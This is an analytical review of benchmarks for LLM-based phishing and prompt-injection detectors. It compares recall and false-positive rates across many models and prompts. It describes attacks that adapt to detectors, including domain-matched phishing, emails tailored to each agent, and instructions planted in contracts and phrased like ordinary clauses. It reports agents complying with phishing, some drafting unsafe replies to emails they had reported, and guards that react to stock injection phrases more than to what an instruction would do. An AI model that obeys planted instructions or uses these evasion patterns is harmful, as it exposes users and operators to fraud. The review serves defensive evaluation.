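Whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini is better depends on what the browser does with a site the model is uncertain about. If the browser lets the user through, only flagged sites count as false alarms, and Safetility is 88% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Gemini. If it blocks the site, every legitimate site the model failed to clear counts as a false alarm. GPT-4.1 failed to clear 61 of the 243 legitimate sites and Gemini failed to clear 26, so their scores fall to 1% and 39%.

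GPT's result is still poor if a person reviews the sites it marks "uncertain". If 1% of 10,000 sites were phishing, GPT would send the reviewer about 2,200 legitimate sites and 5 phishing ones, while Gemini would send about 450 legitimate sites and 7 phishing ones. An "uncertain" verdict is useful when a second look is likely to change the answer, but GPT mostly gave it to legitimate sites.

The sample has only 243 legitimate sites, one per brand. GPT flagged seven of them, so its true FPR on such sites could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.8%. Ji and Kim found that the models' false alarms came mainly from pages that request data from visitors, so a set with more login pages would probably produce more false alarms. If a detector has three possible answers, its published FPR means little without the rate of "uncertain" verdicts on legitimate items.

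### Choosing a limit

Without better evidence about when people give up, an operator can decide how many interruptions are acceptable and calculate the FPR limit from that. An office that would tolerate one lost email per worker per week, at 100 legitimate emails a day, needs an FPR of at most 0.2%. If workers can retrieve blocked mail from a quarantine folder, the office might accept one blocked email a day, or 1%. If the detector only adds a warning banner, 5% might be bearable.

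By this estimate, Litvak's 10% limit is too high for the agent it was meant for, which blocks mail without review. Most offices would switch the agent off if ten emails went missing every day. A limit of 0.2% would rule out all 11 configurations in Litvak's table of each model's best prompt, where the lowest FPR is 0.6%. An office that wants to use one of them should therefore probably start with quarantine or warnings.

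The limit also has to hold for the people whose work looks most suspicious. Suppose one request in a thousand is a specialist chemistry question, and a filter refuses 26% of those and nothing else. Its overall FPR would be 0.026%, well below every limit proposed above, but chemists would still find it unusable.

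## What happens to the scores when attackers adapt

Recall measured on a fixed set of attacks can drop sharply once attackers adapt, and every score that depends on recall drops with it. Researchers often don't test for this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that six had no test on a second benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* used only fixed attacks, so it presents its detection rates as upper bounds.

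### Phishing from matching domains

In 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails in PhishNChips, the sender's domain matches the link's domain. The table shows average recall over the 11 models.

| Prompt | Ordinary phishing | Domain-matched phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Check domains | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Check domains and distrust the text | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Check domains and lean toward blocking | 98.6% | 87.9% |
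| Baseline | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Security first | 93.1% | 96.6% |

The plain domain-checking prompt tells the model to base its decision "primarily" on whether the two domains agree. When an attacker uses the same domain in both places, the check counts in the email's favour. A prompt that also tells the model to distrust the text leaves it with little other evidence. The "baseline" prompt only asks whether the user should click, so the model can weigh everything in the email.

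Litvak concludes that models can recognise this kind of phishing when the prompt doesn't tell them to trust matching domains. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why recall under "baseline" is 81.2%, 26 points higher than on ordinary phishing. One possible reason is that, for ordinary phishing, Litvak favoured malicious links on platforms that models tend to trust, such as Google Docs and GitHub Pages. If unfamiliar domains look more suspicious, some of the 81.2% reflects easier links.

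The prompts that still work after attackers adapt also block a lot of legitimate mail, 23% for "baseline" and 57% for "security first". The same is true of models when they all use the plain domain-checking prompt: those that still work after attackers adapt also block a lot of legitimate mail.

| Model | Ordinary phishing caught | Domain-matched phishing caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
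| Qwen 3 | 97.1% | 94.5% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1% | 65.8% | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 63.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 30.1% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.3% | 19.2% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.4% | 6.8% | 0.2% |

(Qwen's false-positive rate is an inference: its overall recall with this prompt works out at 96.9%, which matches the entry with a 43.3% FPR in Litvak's results.)

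Qwen blocks more than two in five legitimate emails, and a model that blocks that many will catch most attacks of any kind. Litvak nevertheless describes Qwen as effectively immune and credits it with looking at several signals even when the prompt stresses one. The two Claude models are more impressive because they catch nearly two-thirds of domain-matched phishing with few false alarms.

### The reasons the models gave

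With the plain domain-checking prompt, the 11 models wrongly approved domain-matched emails a total of 457 times. In 281 of these cases, the model wrote more than 50 characters, enough to contain a reason. Litvak writes that 98% of the 281 explicitly cite the matching domains, but the share in the paper's own table is 65%. The higher figure may count every answer containing any of the phrases Litvak searched for, including "no red flags", which needn't refer to domains.

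About 183 of the longer answers (65%) cite the matching domains, which is 40% of all 457 errors, short answers included. In about a tenth of the longer answers, the model noted something suspicious but approved the email anyway. Grok found a link's path unusual but wrote that this "does not override domain consistency."

A model's stated reason may also not be the real reason for its answer. The comparison between prompts is better evidence, because the same models caught 81.2% of the same 73 emails under the "baseline" prompt and 43.1% when told to check domains.

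### What the average hides

GPT-4o-mini with the plain domain-checking prompt scores 87% on Safetility, one of the best results in the benchmark. Its false positive rate is low enough that the score depends almost entirely on recall.

| Share of phishing that is domain-matched | Recall | Recall² | Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3%, as in the benchmark | 93.7% | 0.878 | 87% |
| 50% | 64.4% | 0.415 | 41% |
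| 100% | 30.1% | 0.091 | 9% |

Domain-matched emails make up 7.3% of the phishing in the benchmark, so missing them can't lower recall by more than 7.3 points. A detector that caught all the ordinary phishing, missed all 73 domain-matched emails and had a 2% FPR would score 86%, above the 85% cut-off Litvak uses for recommending a configuration.

The 7.3% comes from how Litvak assembled the dataset, and attackers have no reason to keep to it. Once they learn that a company's agent trusts matching domains, they can send only emails with matching domains.

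### Better instructions

Litvak tested whether a better-written prompt would fix the problem. The revised prompt keeps the domain check but adds a warning that attackers can make the domains match. It also includes instructions to consider how well known the domain is, what the email requests and whether the context is plausible, and it allows the model to block an email despite a match. The next table compares the revised prompt with the plain domain-checking prompt on domain-matched phishing, and with the six role prompts on false alarms.

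| Model | Domain-matched phishing caught, plain prompt | Revised prompt | Legitimate mail blocked, average of role prompts | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.8% | 57.5% | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.2% | 65.8% | 32.1% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% | 76.7% | 15.1% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.2% | 84.9% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.7% | 90.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
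| GPT-5.2 | 47.9% | 98.6% | 51.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 94.5% | 91.8% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.6% | 94.5% | 19.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.8% | 98.6% | 70.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 95.9% | 81.2% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 78.1% | 98.6% | 24.6% | 79.9% |

Better instructions help some models. With them, GPT-4o-mini caught 56 of the 73 emails instead of 22, while its recall on ordinary phishing fell only from 98.7% to 97.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of phishing, which raised its overall Safetility to 79%, from 67% with its best earlier prompt.

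The same revised prompt made other models unusable. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail, up from 2.6% with the plain domain-checking prompt. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the revision raises the FPR from 3.8% to 8.2% and lowers overall Safetility from 87% to 67%. Judged by Safetility, the revised prompt is better for GPT-4o-mini only if more than about 30% of phishing is domain-matched.

Litvak attributes these differences to a model's "pre-deployment disposition", the habits it acquired in training. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama treat permission to block as a narrow exception, while the Claude models, Mistral and DeepSeek treat it as a reason for general suspicion. Qwen already checks more than the domains, so extra instructions only interfere, and its recall on ordinary phishing fell from 97.1% to 83.2%.

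This describes the results reasonably well, but it is a weak explanation because Litvak used the same results to sort the models. GPT-5.2, Grok and Gemini 3 Flash aren't in any of the groups, and Qwen is in a group by itself. A simpler theory is that some models block more mail than others whatever they are told. That fits the Claude models and GPT-5.2, which also blocked the most mail under the role prompts, but not DeepSeek or Mistral, whose FPRs were moderate under the role prompts and very high under the revised prompt. A good test would be to sort new models by how they respond to an unrelated task, predict their FPRs under the revised prompt, and then measure those FPRs.

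The recall figures are also rough. Litvak gives each model a margin of error of 10 to 12 points on the 73 emails, so the order of the models above 90% means little. The emails share a few business scenarios of varying difficulty. With the plain domain-checking prompt, the models caught 28.7% of fake client proposals and 51.3% of quick file shares, so a different mix of scenarios would have changed the results. The FPRs come from 1,000 emails, and the gap between 8.2% and 67.6% is far too large to be chance.

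An operator should test a prompt on the exact model that will use it. Attackers can also adapt to the revised prompt, and in a ten-email follow-up most of the hardest emails still got through, so Litvak calls for lookup tools.

### Emails adapted to each agent

PhishNChips tests one weakness that its author already knew about. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) looked for weaknesses automatically, tailoring emails to each agent's past responses. They counted an email as caught if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed, and counted the agent as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply.

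| Agent | Caught, public corpora | Caught, synthetic emails before tailoring | Caught, tailored emails | Complied, tailored emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 100% | 92% | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 75% | 17% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 83% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 45% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

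The public corpora made all six agents look equally safe. Most of those emails are about twenty years old, and many rely on urgency and appeals to authority, which agents detect easily. GPT-5.4 caught only a quarter of one set of calmer emails, but it caught every email when the experimenters wrote the same kind of request with urgency and appeals to authority.

Each figure for tailored emails comes from only about a dozen phishing messages. Tan and colleagues also kept the most successful version from 25 rounds of tailoring, so luck probably exaggerates the worst results. A perfect score can also hide a weakness. Gemini caught every email tailored to Gemini but only 64% of those tailored to Qwen, so the search against Qwen一found a weakness in Gemini that the search against Gemini missed. The evidence for Sonnet is stronger, because it caught all of the roughly 70 emails tailored to any of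 the six agents.

An agent can also resist tailored phishing by being suspicious of everything. Tan and colleagues tested nine more agents on seven sets of 20 emails each. Pooling their results, and counting only the emails that an agent explicitly reported as phishing, gives:

| Agent | Phishing reported (of 82) | Legitimate mail reported (of 58) | Complied with phishing (of 82) |
|---|---|---|---|
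| GPT-5.6 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 81 | 24 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 3 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen-turbo | 6 | 0 | 39 |
| Qwen-max | 5 | 0 | 65 |

GPT-5.6 reported every phishing email but also a third of the legitimate ones, so its Safetility would be about 0.2%. Haiku's would be about 95%, although with only 58 legitimate emails its true FPR could be as high as 12%. Haiku blocked far more legitimate mail in PhishNChips under most prompts. Recall also doesn't measure whether a model complies with an email it reports. Haiku left only two phishing emails unreported but complied with six, so it drafted unsafe replies to at least four that it had reported.

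Detectors can still catch phishing when language models write it instead of people. *CyberCane* (2026) replaced human-written phishing with phishing written by language models and kept the legitimate mail the same. With a 1% false-positive budget, recall for most methods changed by no more than about two points. The exception was a word-frequency method that used only phishing examples. Its recall was 44% on the human-written phishing and 27% on the new emails. An attacker who uses a model to write better prose is therefore a smaller problem than one who revises emails based on what the detector lets through.

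Some tests count translation as an attack, though it may raise the false positive rate (FPR) more than it lowers recall. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), the models reached 95% accuracy on ordinary tests, but attacks succeeded 10% to 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's recall was no lower on Bangla emails than on English ones, but its FPR rose from 2.4% to 30.6%. Reporting only how often translated attacks succeed would leave out the harm to people whose legitimate Bangla emails are flagged as phishing.

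### Injection guards on legal contracts

Attackers can also adapt to the documents a detector reads. A company that uses an LLM to review contracts receives them from the other side in a negotiation, and that side may gain from misleading the review. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven prompt-injection guards on 683 contracts from Ivo AI, the contract-review company where they work, and on 510 public ones. In some copies they planted instructions to the reviewing model, and they wrote several of these instructions in the style of ordinary contract clauses.

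| Detector | Clean contracts flagged, company | Clean contracts flagged, public | Attacks caught at 1% FPR, company | Attacks caught at 1% FPR, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 23.9% |

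The worst guard flagged 92.4% of the company's clean contracts and all the public ones. Two guards did worse than chance at scoring a company contract higher with a planted instruction than without it. For comparison, the team wrote five simple text patterns based on well-known injection phrases. These caught 22% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of the company's clean contracts. No guard caught more attacks while flagging fewer of those contracts.

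Contract length explains part of the false alarms. Most guards process a contract in pieces of about 400 words and flag the whole contract if they flag any piece. A typical contract has 13 pieces, so a false positive rate of 1% per piece would become about 12% per contract if the errors were independent.

The guards' scores also depend more on wording than on what an instruction would do. Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied wording and effect separately. Adding a stock injection phrase raised Prompt Guard 2 86M's average score by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the sentence asked for. The same phrase raised ProtectAI v2's average score by 0.46, and a standard legal opening, "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", raised it by nearly the same amount. Wolf Defender was the best at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones, but it flagged the harmful ones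 only 28 percentage points more often.

Two detectors that did well against fixed attacks on software agents did much worse on contracts. At the same 1% false positive rate, Horizon Labs caught 82% of the AgentDojo attacks in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, and Wolf Defender caught 74%. On contracts, Horizon Labs caught about a third and Wolf Defender under 3%.

General-purpose models with a suitable prompt did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the 1,193 clean contracts and gave every contract with an attack on the reviewing model a higher score than its clean copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1.7% of the company's contracts and 5.0% of the public ones. When Opus checked only the pieces that Haiku flagged, the two models together caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms on the company's contracts, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus throughout.

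This comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, because Heimann and colleagues wrote the models' prompt for exactly this threat but used ready-made guards from other developers. Nobody tailored attacks to Opus either, so its good score on new fixed attacks doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

### Combining several signals

A detector that combines the text, the links and the sender's technical details should be harder to fool than one that relies on a single signal, because the attacker has to fake all three in the same email instead of just one.

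In *MultiPhishGuard*, Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this principle. Three copies of GPT-4o examine an email's body, links and header data, and a learned rule sets the weight of each verdict for that email. They tested the detector on 979 phishing and 3,000 legitimate emails, and removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Version | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
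| Full system | 99.80% | 2.73% |
| Without the link agent | 97.96% | 11.33% |
| Without the header agent | 97.14% | 5.83% |
| With fixed weights | 99.18% | 5.80% |
| Without adversarial training | 98.77% | 6.00% |
| One GPT-4o agent for the whole email | 99.39% | 20.47% |

The single agent already caught nearly all malicious emails, so the full system's main benefit is fewer false alarms. It blocked 82 legitimate emails instead of 614, which raised Safetility from about 3% to 99%. Removing the link agent increased the false positive rate the most.

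These results support combining signals on ordinary email but don't show that this approach withstands attackers who adapt. Xue and colleagues used altered emails to train the system but didn't report testing the finished system against an attacker who had adapted to it. All the phishing came from two public collections and all the legitimate mail from four others, mostly from the 2000s. Some of the learned weighting may therefore reflect where an email came from.

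Signals can also fail together. An attacker who owns a domain can make it match the link and set up valid sender authentication for it, so two apparently separate checks would both pass.

Litvak suggests a cheaper combination, in which a second model checks whatever Grok 4.1 Fast approves, but hasn't tested it. Judging by the benchmark's figures, the choice of second model seems to matter a great deal. Adding Qwen, one of Litvak's suggestions, would raise the FPR to at least 43%, because the pair blocks everything either model blocks. Adding GPT-4o-mini with the revised prompt instead would give an FPR between 8.2% and 13.2%, depending on how far the two models' false alarms overlap, and the pair would catch at least 77% of domain-matched phishing. Even the lower end of that FPR range is close to Litvak's 10% limit.

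### Putting robustness into a score

The simplest way to report robustness is to give it a separate column. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of AI-written text, reports the share of correct verdicts that an attack reverses, alongside recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection* (2025), which covers AI-generated images, divides accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack.

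Relative measures like these can give bad detectors high scores. A detector that blocks everything never changes its verdict, so it looks perfectly robust. The "baseline" prompt misses 45% of ordinary phishing, yet its ratio of recall on domain-matched phishing to recall on ordinary phishing would be 1.48, higher than that of any domain-checking prompt. Recall under attack, reported with the FPR, is more useful. *Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting recall for each family of attacks at a strict false-positive budget, together with the FPR on realistic traffic.

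*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) gives operators one number to sort by. It ranks 30 malware detectors by a weighted score that combines detection at launch, detection on later data, speed and robustness. Robustness is the area under a curve of detection against attack strength, so detectors score higher if they keep detecting malware as attacks get stronger. But a detector can have a good average over many attack strengths and still fail against one easy attack.

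Tan and colleagues use a weighted score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), made up of missed phishing (50%), compliance (30%) and one minus F1 (20%). False alarms affect only F1, so they have little effect on the score. An agent that flagged all 20 emails in a set with 11 phishing emails, and complied with none, would score 0.058. Claude Opus 4.8 got that score on one such set because it handled all nine legitimate emails in ways that count as flagging, such as archiving them.

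The third option is to score a detector on the type of attack it handles worst. The table shows Safetility scores for six configurations from PhishNChips at different shares of domain-matched phishing.

| Configuration | FPR | 7.3% domain-matched | 50% domain-matched | Worst case (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, check domains and lean toward blocking | 5.0% | 91% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, check domains and distrust the text | 2.0% | 87% | 49% | 18% |
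| GPT-4o-mini, check domains | 3.8% | 87% | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, check domains | 4.6% | 80% | 61% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 2.8% | 79% | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini, revised prompt | 8.2% | 67% | 55% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt nearly match or beat Sonnet on the benchmark's mixture, but fall far behind it in the worst case. Grok scores highest in every column, even above GPT-4o-mini with the revised prompt, which Litvak recommends for use against sophisticated attackers. With only 73 emails, however, the worst-case scores of Grok, Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini with the revised prompt are too close to rank reliably.

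A worst-case score is suitable when attackers know the detector's weakness and can easily exploit it. It is less suitable when the worst attack is rare or hard to carry out, because it ignores performance on all other attacks. It also depends on which attacks the tester included, so a vendor could raise its score by leaving out one that its detector often misses. Testing more attack types also tends to lower the score by chance. If a detector catches 80% of each of twelve attack types, and a tester tries 50 examples of each, the lowest measured recall would be about 71% on average.

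The best table for an email agent probably has a separate recall column for each attack type, the number of emails tested, and a single FPR for the whole configuration. An operator can then set a minimum recall for any attack that is easy to carry out, such as domain-matched phishing, and compare the configurations that meet it on the mix of phishing they expect. With a 60% minimum, the operator would reject GPT-4o-mini with the plain prompt, however well it did on everything else.

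## Whether tools and outside evidence can close the gap

A polite request to review a contract can read the same whether a supplier or a criminal wrote it, so rewording the detector's prompt won't help it tell the two apart. If phishing and legitimate emails have the same mix of text, a detector that reads only the text will block the same share of each. Its recall on these emails will then equal its false-positive rate (FPR), making Recall minus FPR zero. To do better, the detector needs a fact that isn't in the email, such as whether the company has dealt with the sender before.

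This is the strongest argument for letting detectors call tools. Litvak makes a version of it, concluding that models miss domain-matched phishing mainly because they lack information. How much tools can help depends on how much phishing has the same text as legitimate mail, and on whether attackers can also control what the tools return.

### The retest of ten emails

Litvak's main evidence is a follow-up test of the revised prompt, which warns that attackers can make the domains match. Litvak retested ten domain-matched phishing emails that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had all approved in the main benchmark, using the same models and prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each approved nine again, and Grok approved seven.

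This result was almost certain because the models had already approved all ten emails, and at the benchmark's temperature of 0 their answers should barely change. The five blocks out of 30 verdicts therefore mostly measure variation between runs and don't show how much domain-matched phishing gets past the revised prompt. On all 73 domain-matched emails, GPT-4o-mini missed 23%, Gemini 42% and Grok 15%.

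The overlap between the models' mistakes is better evidence. Those percentages correspond to 17, 31 and 11 missed emails. If the mistakes were independent, all three models would have missed about one email in common, but they shared at least ten, including nearly all of Grok's. Missing information would explain the overlap, although similar training could also have led the models to make the same mistakes.

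With the same prompt, three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2) each missed only one of the 73 emails, so each must have blocked at least nine of these ten. All three also blocked too much legitimate mail to be usable. But GPT-5.2 blocked nearly all the domain-matched phishing and only about a third of the legitimate mail, almost all of which also has matching domains. The text must therefore contain some useful evidence, but not enough for an acceptable FPR.

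The models' stated reasons give mixed evidence on whether tools would help. Grok approved one email partly because its domain, which contained the word "Chevrolet", seemed to fit the carmaker's official dealer network in Brazil, but Grok had no way to check this. It blocked another because the email promised a proposal but linked to an image file. Litvak presents this mismatch as the kind of technical signal that tools would supply, yet Grok found it in the text.

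Litvak tested no tools and acknowledges not measuring their speed, cost or difficulty of integration. The paper describes the ten emails as real rather than synthetic, but only their links are real.

### The flow.page example

In Litvak's sample of domain-matched phishing, the sender's address and the link are both on flow.page. Nine of the 11 models approved the email when given the plain domain-checking prompt. Litvak defines this kind of attack as one where the attacker registers the domain. But flow.page appears to be a shared service, run by Flowcode, where anyone can publish a page of links. If so, the attacker only had to open an account, and a domain-age lookup would return the age of the service, which would make the email look safer.

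Sender authentication, which checks whether a domain's owner has authorised a message, would probably work better here. Someone who opens a page on a shared service can't normally send authenticated email from that service's domain. Litvak made up the sender's address and gave the models no authentication results. However, an attacker who owned the domain could pass authentication, so this check would miss the attack that the example is meant to illustrate.

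Litvak doesn't report how many of the 73 emails use shared services. The number could be large, because Litvak favoured trusted hosting platforms when choosing the phishing links. Without that count, it is hard to estimate how many of the missed emails a domain-age lookup would catch.

### What each tool can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | Attacks it misses | Legitimate items it may count against |
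|---|---|---|---|
| Domain age | When someone registered the domain | Shared services, hacked sites, domains bought well in advance | New businesses |
| Threat lists | Someone has reported the link | Attacks nobody has reported yet | Hacked sites whose owners have since cleaned them |
| Loading the page | What the page showed the scanner | Pages that show scanners something harmless | Ordinary login pages |
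| Web search | Which domain a brand uses, and whether a site is well known | Lures that imitate no brand | Small or new organisations |
| Known senders | The company has dealt with this address before | Hacked accounts of colleagues and suppliers | New customers and job applicants |

A patient attacker can cheaply fake domain age by buying several domains and leaving them unused until they no longer look new. The check still makes it harder to quickly replace a domain that a company has blocked. None of the tool-using detectors described below has separate results for domain age or for a list of known senders, so those two rows are based on reasoning alone.

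Threat lists would score misleadingly well on PhishNChips. The benchmark's phishing links came from PhishTank and OpenPhish, so a tool that checked links against those two lists could catch every phishing email, including the ten in the retest. A fair test would give the tool only the entries that were on the lists when each email arrived.

An agent can also use outside evidence to clear legitimate mail that a domain-checking prompt would often block, such as a colleague's email with a link to a shared document. If company records showed that the sender was a colleague, and the message passed authentication, the agent could reasonably let it through. Litvak suggests using lists of approved senders and records of past correspondence, which could reduce false alarms as well as catch attacks. But a criminal who took over the colleague's account would get through too.

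### Searching for a brand's real domain

Many phishing pages imitate a known company, so a detector can compare the page's address with the company's real one. Earlier systems used a fixed list of brands, which their owners had to keep up to date. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, replaced the list with a language model. Their system, PhishLLM, finds the logo on a page and prompts the model with a description of it to get the brand's domain. It then checks the answer by searching for images of that domain's logo. It flags a page that imitates a brand at the wrong address and asks for credentials, unless Google has indexed the page's domain.

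The exception for indexed domains prevents false alarms when a bank uses several domains, but it would also let through a phishing page on a popular hosting service. PhishLLM therefore keeps a list of hosting services and skips the exception for them. A domain-age lookup would need the same correction for domains like flow.page.

In a field study, PhishLLM found 1,340 phishing pages that were new at the time, compared with 178 and 107 for two earlier detectors. Those detectors relied on fixed brand lists, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of searching from the value of the language model. The threat model assumes attackers know how the detector works but leaves out hacked legitimate sites.

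Cao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that PhishAgent, which combines online lookups with a stored collection of brand information, produced fewer false positives and false negatives on three real-world datasets and strongly resisted several kinds of attack. But *Role-Aware Multi-modal federated learning system for detecting phishing webpages* (2025) notes that PhishAgent's performance drops sharply without the online lookups. This suggests that the lookups supply useful information, but it also means that an outage or an attack on the search results could disable much of the detector.

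### An agent that chooses its tools

*MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent five tools, for reading a page's text, inspecting a screenshot, examining individual images, searching the web, and following links or redirects. After each step, the agent chooses which tool to use next. It also keeps a memory of the pages it has investigated and their verdicts. If it finds enough similar pages there, it takes a majority vote of their verdicts without investigating further.

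Chen and colleagues tested it on SocPhish, their collection of 516 phishing and 2,249 harmless links from social media. They don't report false positive rates, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures are enough to estimate them.

| Version | Recall | Approximate FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.4% | 2% |
| Without screenshots | 88.6% | 35% |
| Without web search | 76.0% | 12% |
| Without page text | 72.8% | 7% |
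| All five tools, no memory | 63.7% | 5% |
| Tools in a fixed order, no memory | 81.0% | 53% |
| One prompt with page text and screenshot | 71.1% | 2% |

The single-prompt baseline in the last row, which makes no tool calls, has about the same FPR as the full system but catches 20 points less phishing. The agent with all five tools but no memory catches even less phishing than this baseline and raises more false alarms. On these figures, the tools only help when the agent can also draw on earlier cases.

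The single prompt also used outside evidence, because it was given the contents of the linked page. The experiment therefore measures the value of letting an agent investigate further, not how much an email agent would gain from seeing the linked page at all. The full system is also hard to compare with the other versions, because its figures imply that about a fifth of the test links were phishing, while theirs imply about half. If the harmless links differed as well, part of the gap in FPR comes from the data.

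The agent raised many more false alarms on two public datasets, TR-OP and DynaPD, each with equal numbers of phishing and harmless sites. Its figures imply an FPR of 12.5% on TR-OP and 28% on DynaPD.

| Detector on TR-OP | Recall | Approximate FPR | Safetility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoPhishAgent | 98.6% | 12.5% | 24% |
| PhishLLM | 72.0% | 6% | 48% |
| URLTran, which reads only the web address | 97.7% | under 2% | 95% |

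URLTran does best on TR-OP without looking anything up. The harmless sites in TR-OP come from a ranking of the 50,000 most popular domains, so their addresses are probably easy to recognise. URLTran's recall fell to 80.4% on SocPhish, where many phishing links use shortened addresses or trusted hosts. A test of outside evidence needs links like these, because a detector can score well on an easier dataset without that evidence.

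Amazon uses MemoPhishAgent on about 60,000 high-risk links a week, and an outside security service checks the ones it flags. Chen and colleagues favoured recall because a missed phishing link is worse than a wasted check. If the mix of links resembles SocPhish, an FPR of 2% would mean about 1,000 wasted checks a week, and 12.5% about 6,000. The paper's abstract gives 91.44% as the recall in production, but this is the SocPhish figure. The service checks only flagged links, so its checks can't show how many phishing links the system missed.

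Nobody adapted an attack to the finished agent, but Chen and colleagues did add false assurances of legitimacy to screenshots of phishing pages. This cut the recall of an earlier two-stage detector from 80% to 52%, but MemoPhishAgent's only from 90% to 88%. The agent's accuracy fell much further, from 96% to 86%. A two-point loss of recall can't account for a ten-point drop in accuracy, so most of the drop must have come from extra false alarms, which the paper doesn't explain.

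### When the page won't load

Reading the linked page helps a detector only if it sees what the victim would see. Attackers often use cloaking, which shows a harmless page or an error to anything that looks like a security scanner. In *PhishLumos*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2025) found that cloaking or access errors hid 77% of the links from automated scanners in 103 phishing campaigns recorded by Japan's national incident response team. The share rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024.

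The PhishLumos system responds to a blocked page by examining how the attacker hosts it. Several GPT-4.1 agents search past scans, server addresses and security certificates for links to earlier phishing. For example, they might find that a blank page shares a server with a site that imitated a bank two weeks earlier. The agents then write a rule to identify other pages in the same campaign and test it on a sample of past scans.

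Chiba and colleagues counted a campaign as detected if its first link led to a valid rule. They measured false alarms on 1,000 legitimate websites.

| Detector | Recall, 18 campaigns with readable pages | Recall, 85 campaigns without | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishLumos | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ChatPhishDetector | 100% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| Phishpedia | 83.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| VisualPhishNet | 66.7% | 0% | 34.7% |

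The other three detectors depend mainly on a page's content. ChatPhishDetector, which also uses a language model, matched PhishLumos when the content was available but missed two-thirds of campaigns when it wasn't. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that outside facts can recover attacks that a model would miss from the content alone. The rules also found an average of 93.0% of a campaign's known links with the search of hosting records, but only 56.1% without it.

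The FPR is less convincing because the legitimate sites included established companies and top-ranking websites, which have long histories and their own servers. A new shop on cheap hosting could easily share a server with a phishing site, and the test wouldn't show how often PhishLumos flags such shops.

Chiba and colleagues report that the system identified campaigns a median of eight days before the response team confirmed them, but this lead also needs a live test. The campaigns ended in March 2025, and the version of GPT-4.1 the system used dates from April 2025, so the researchers must have reconstructed the lead from dated records. They don't describe limiting the agents to records that existed when each campaign began. If the agents could see later reports, a live system would have less evidence to work with.

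PhishLumos also targets large campaigns rather than one-off attacks. A criminal who registers one domain and uses a separate server to attack one company may leave no history to find. Attackers who knew about PhishLumos could also stop reusing servers and certificates, which would cost them money across hundreds of sites but not much for one. The 103 past campaigns include no attackers who adapted to the system.

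### When the tools are wrong

The main argument against relying on tools is that an agent that trusts a lookup will make mistakes whenever the lookup is wrong, so attackers can target the lookup instead of the agent.

Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, measured how well language models handle bad tool results. Zhang gave models the outputs of four detectors that examine connections between computers, and asked the models to identify the kind of attack, if any. Zhang then corrupted one or more of the detectors so that they reported the same wrong answer. The models could also pass the case to a person, but this counted as an error.

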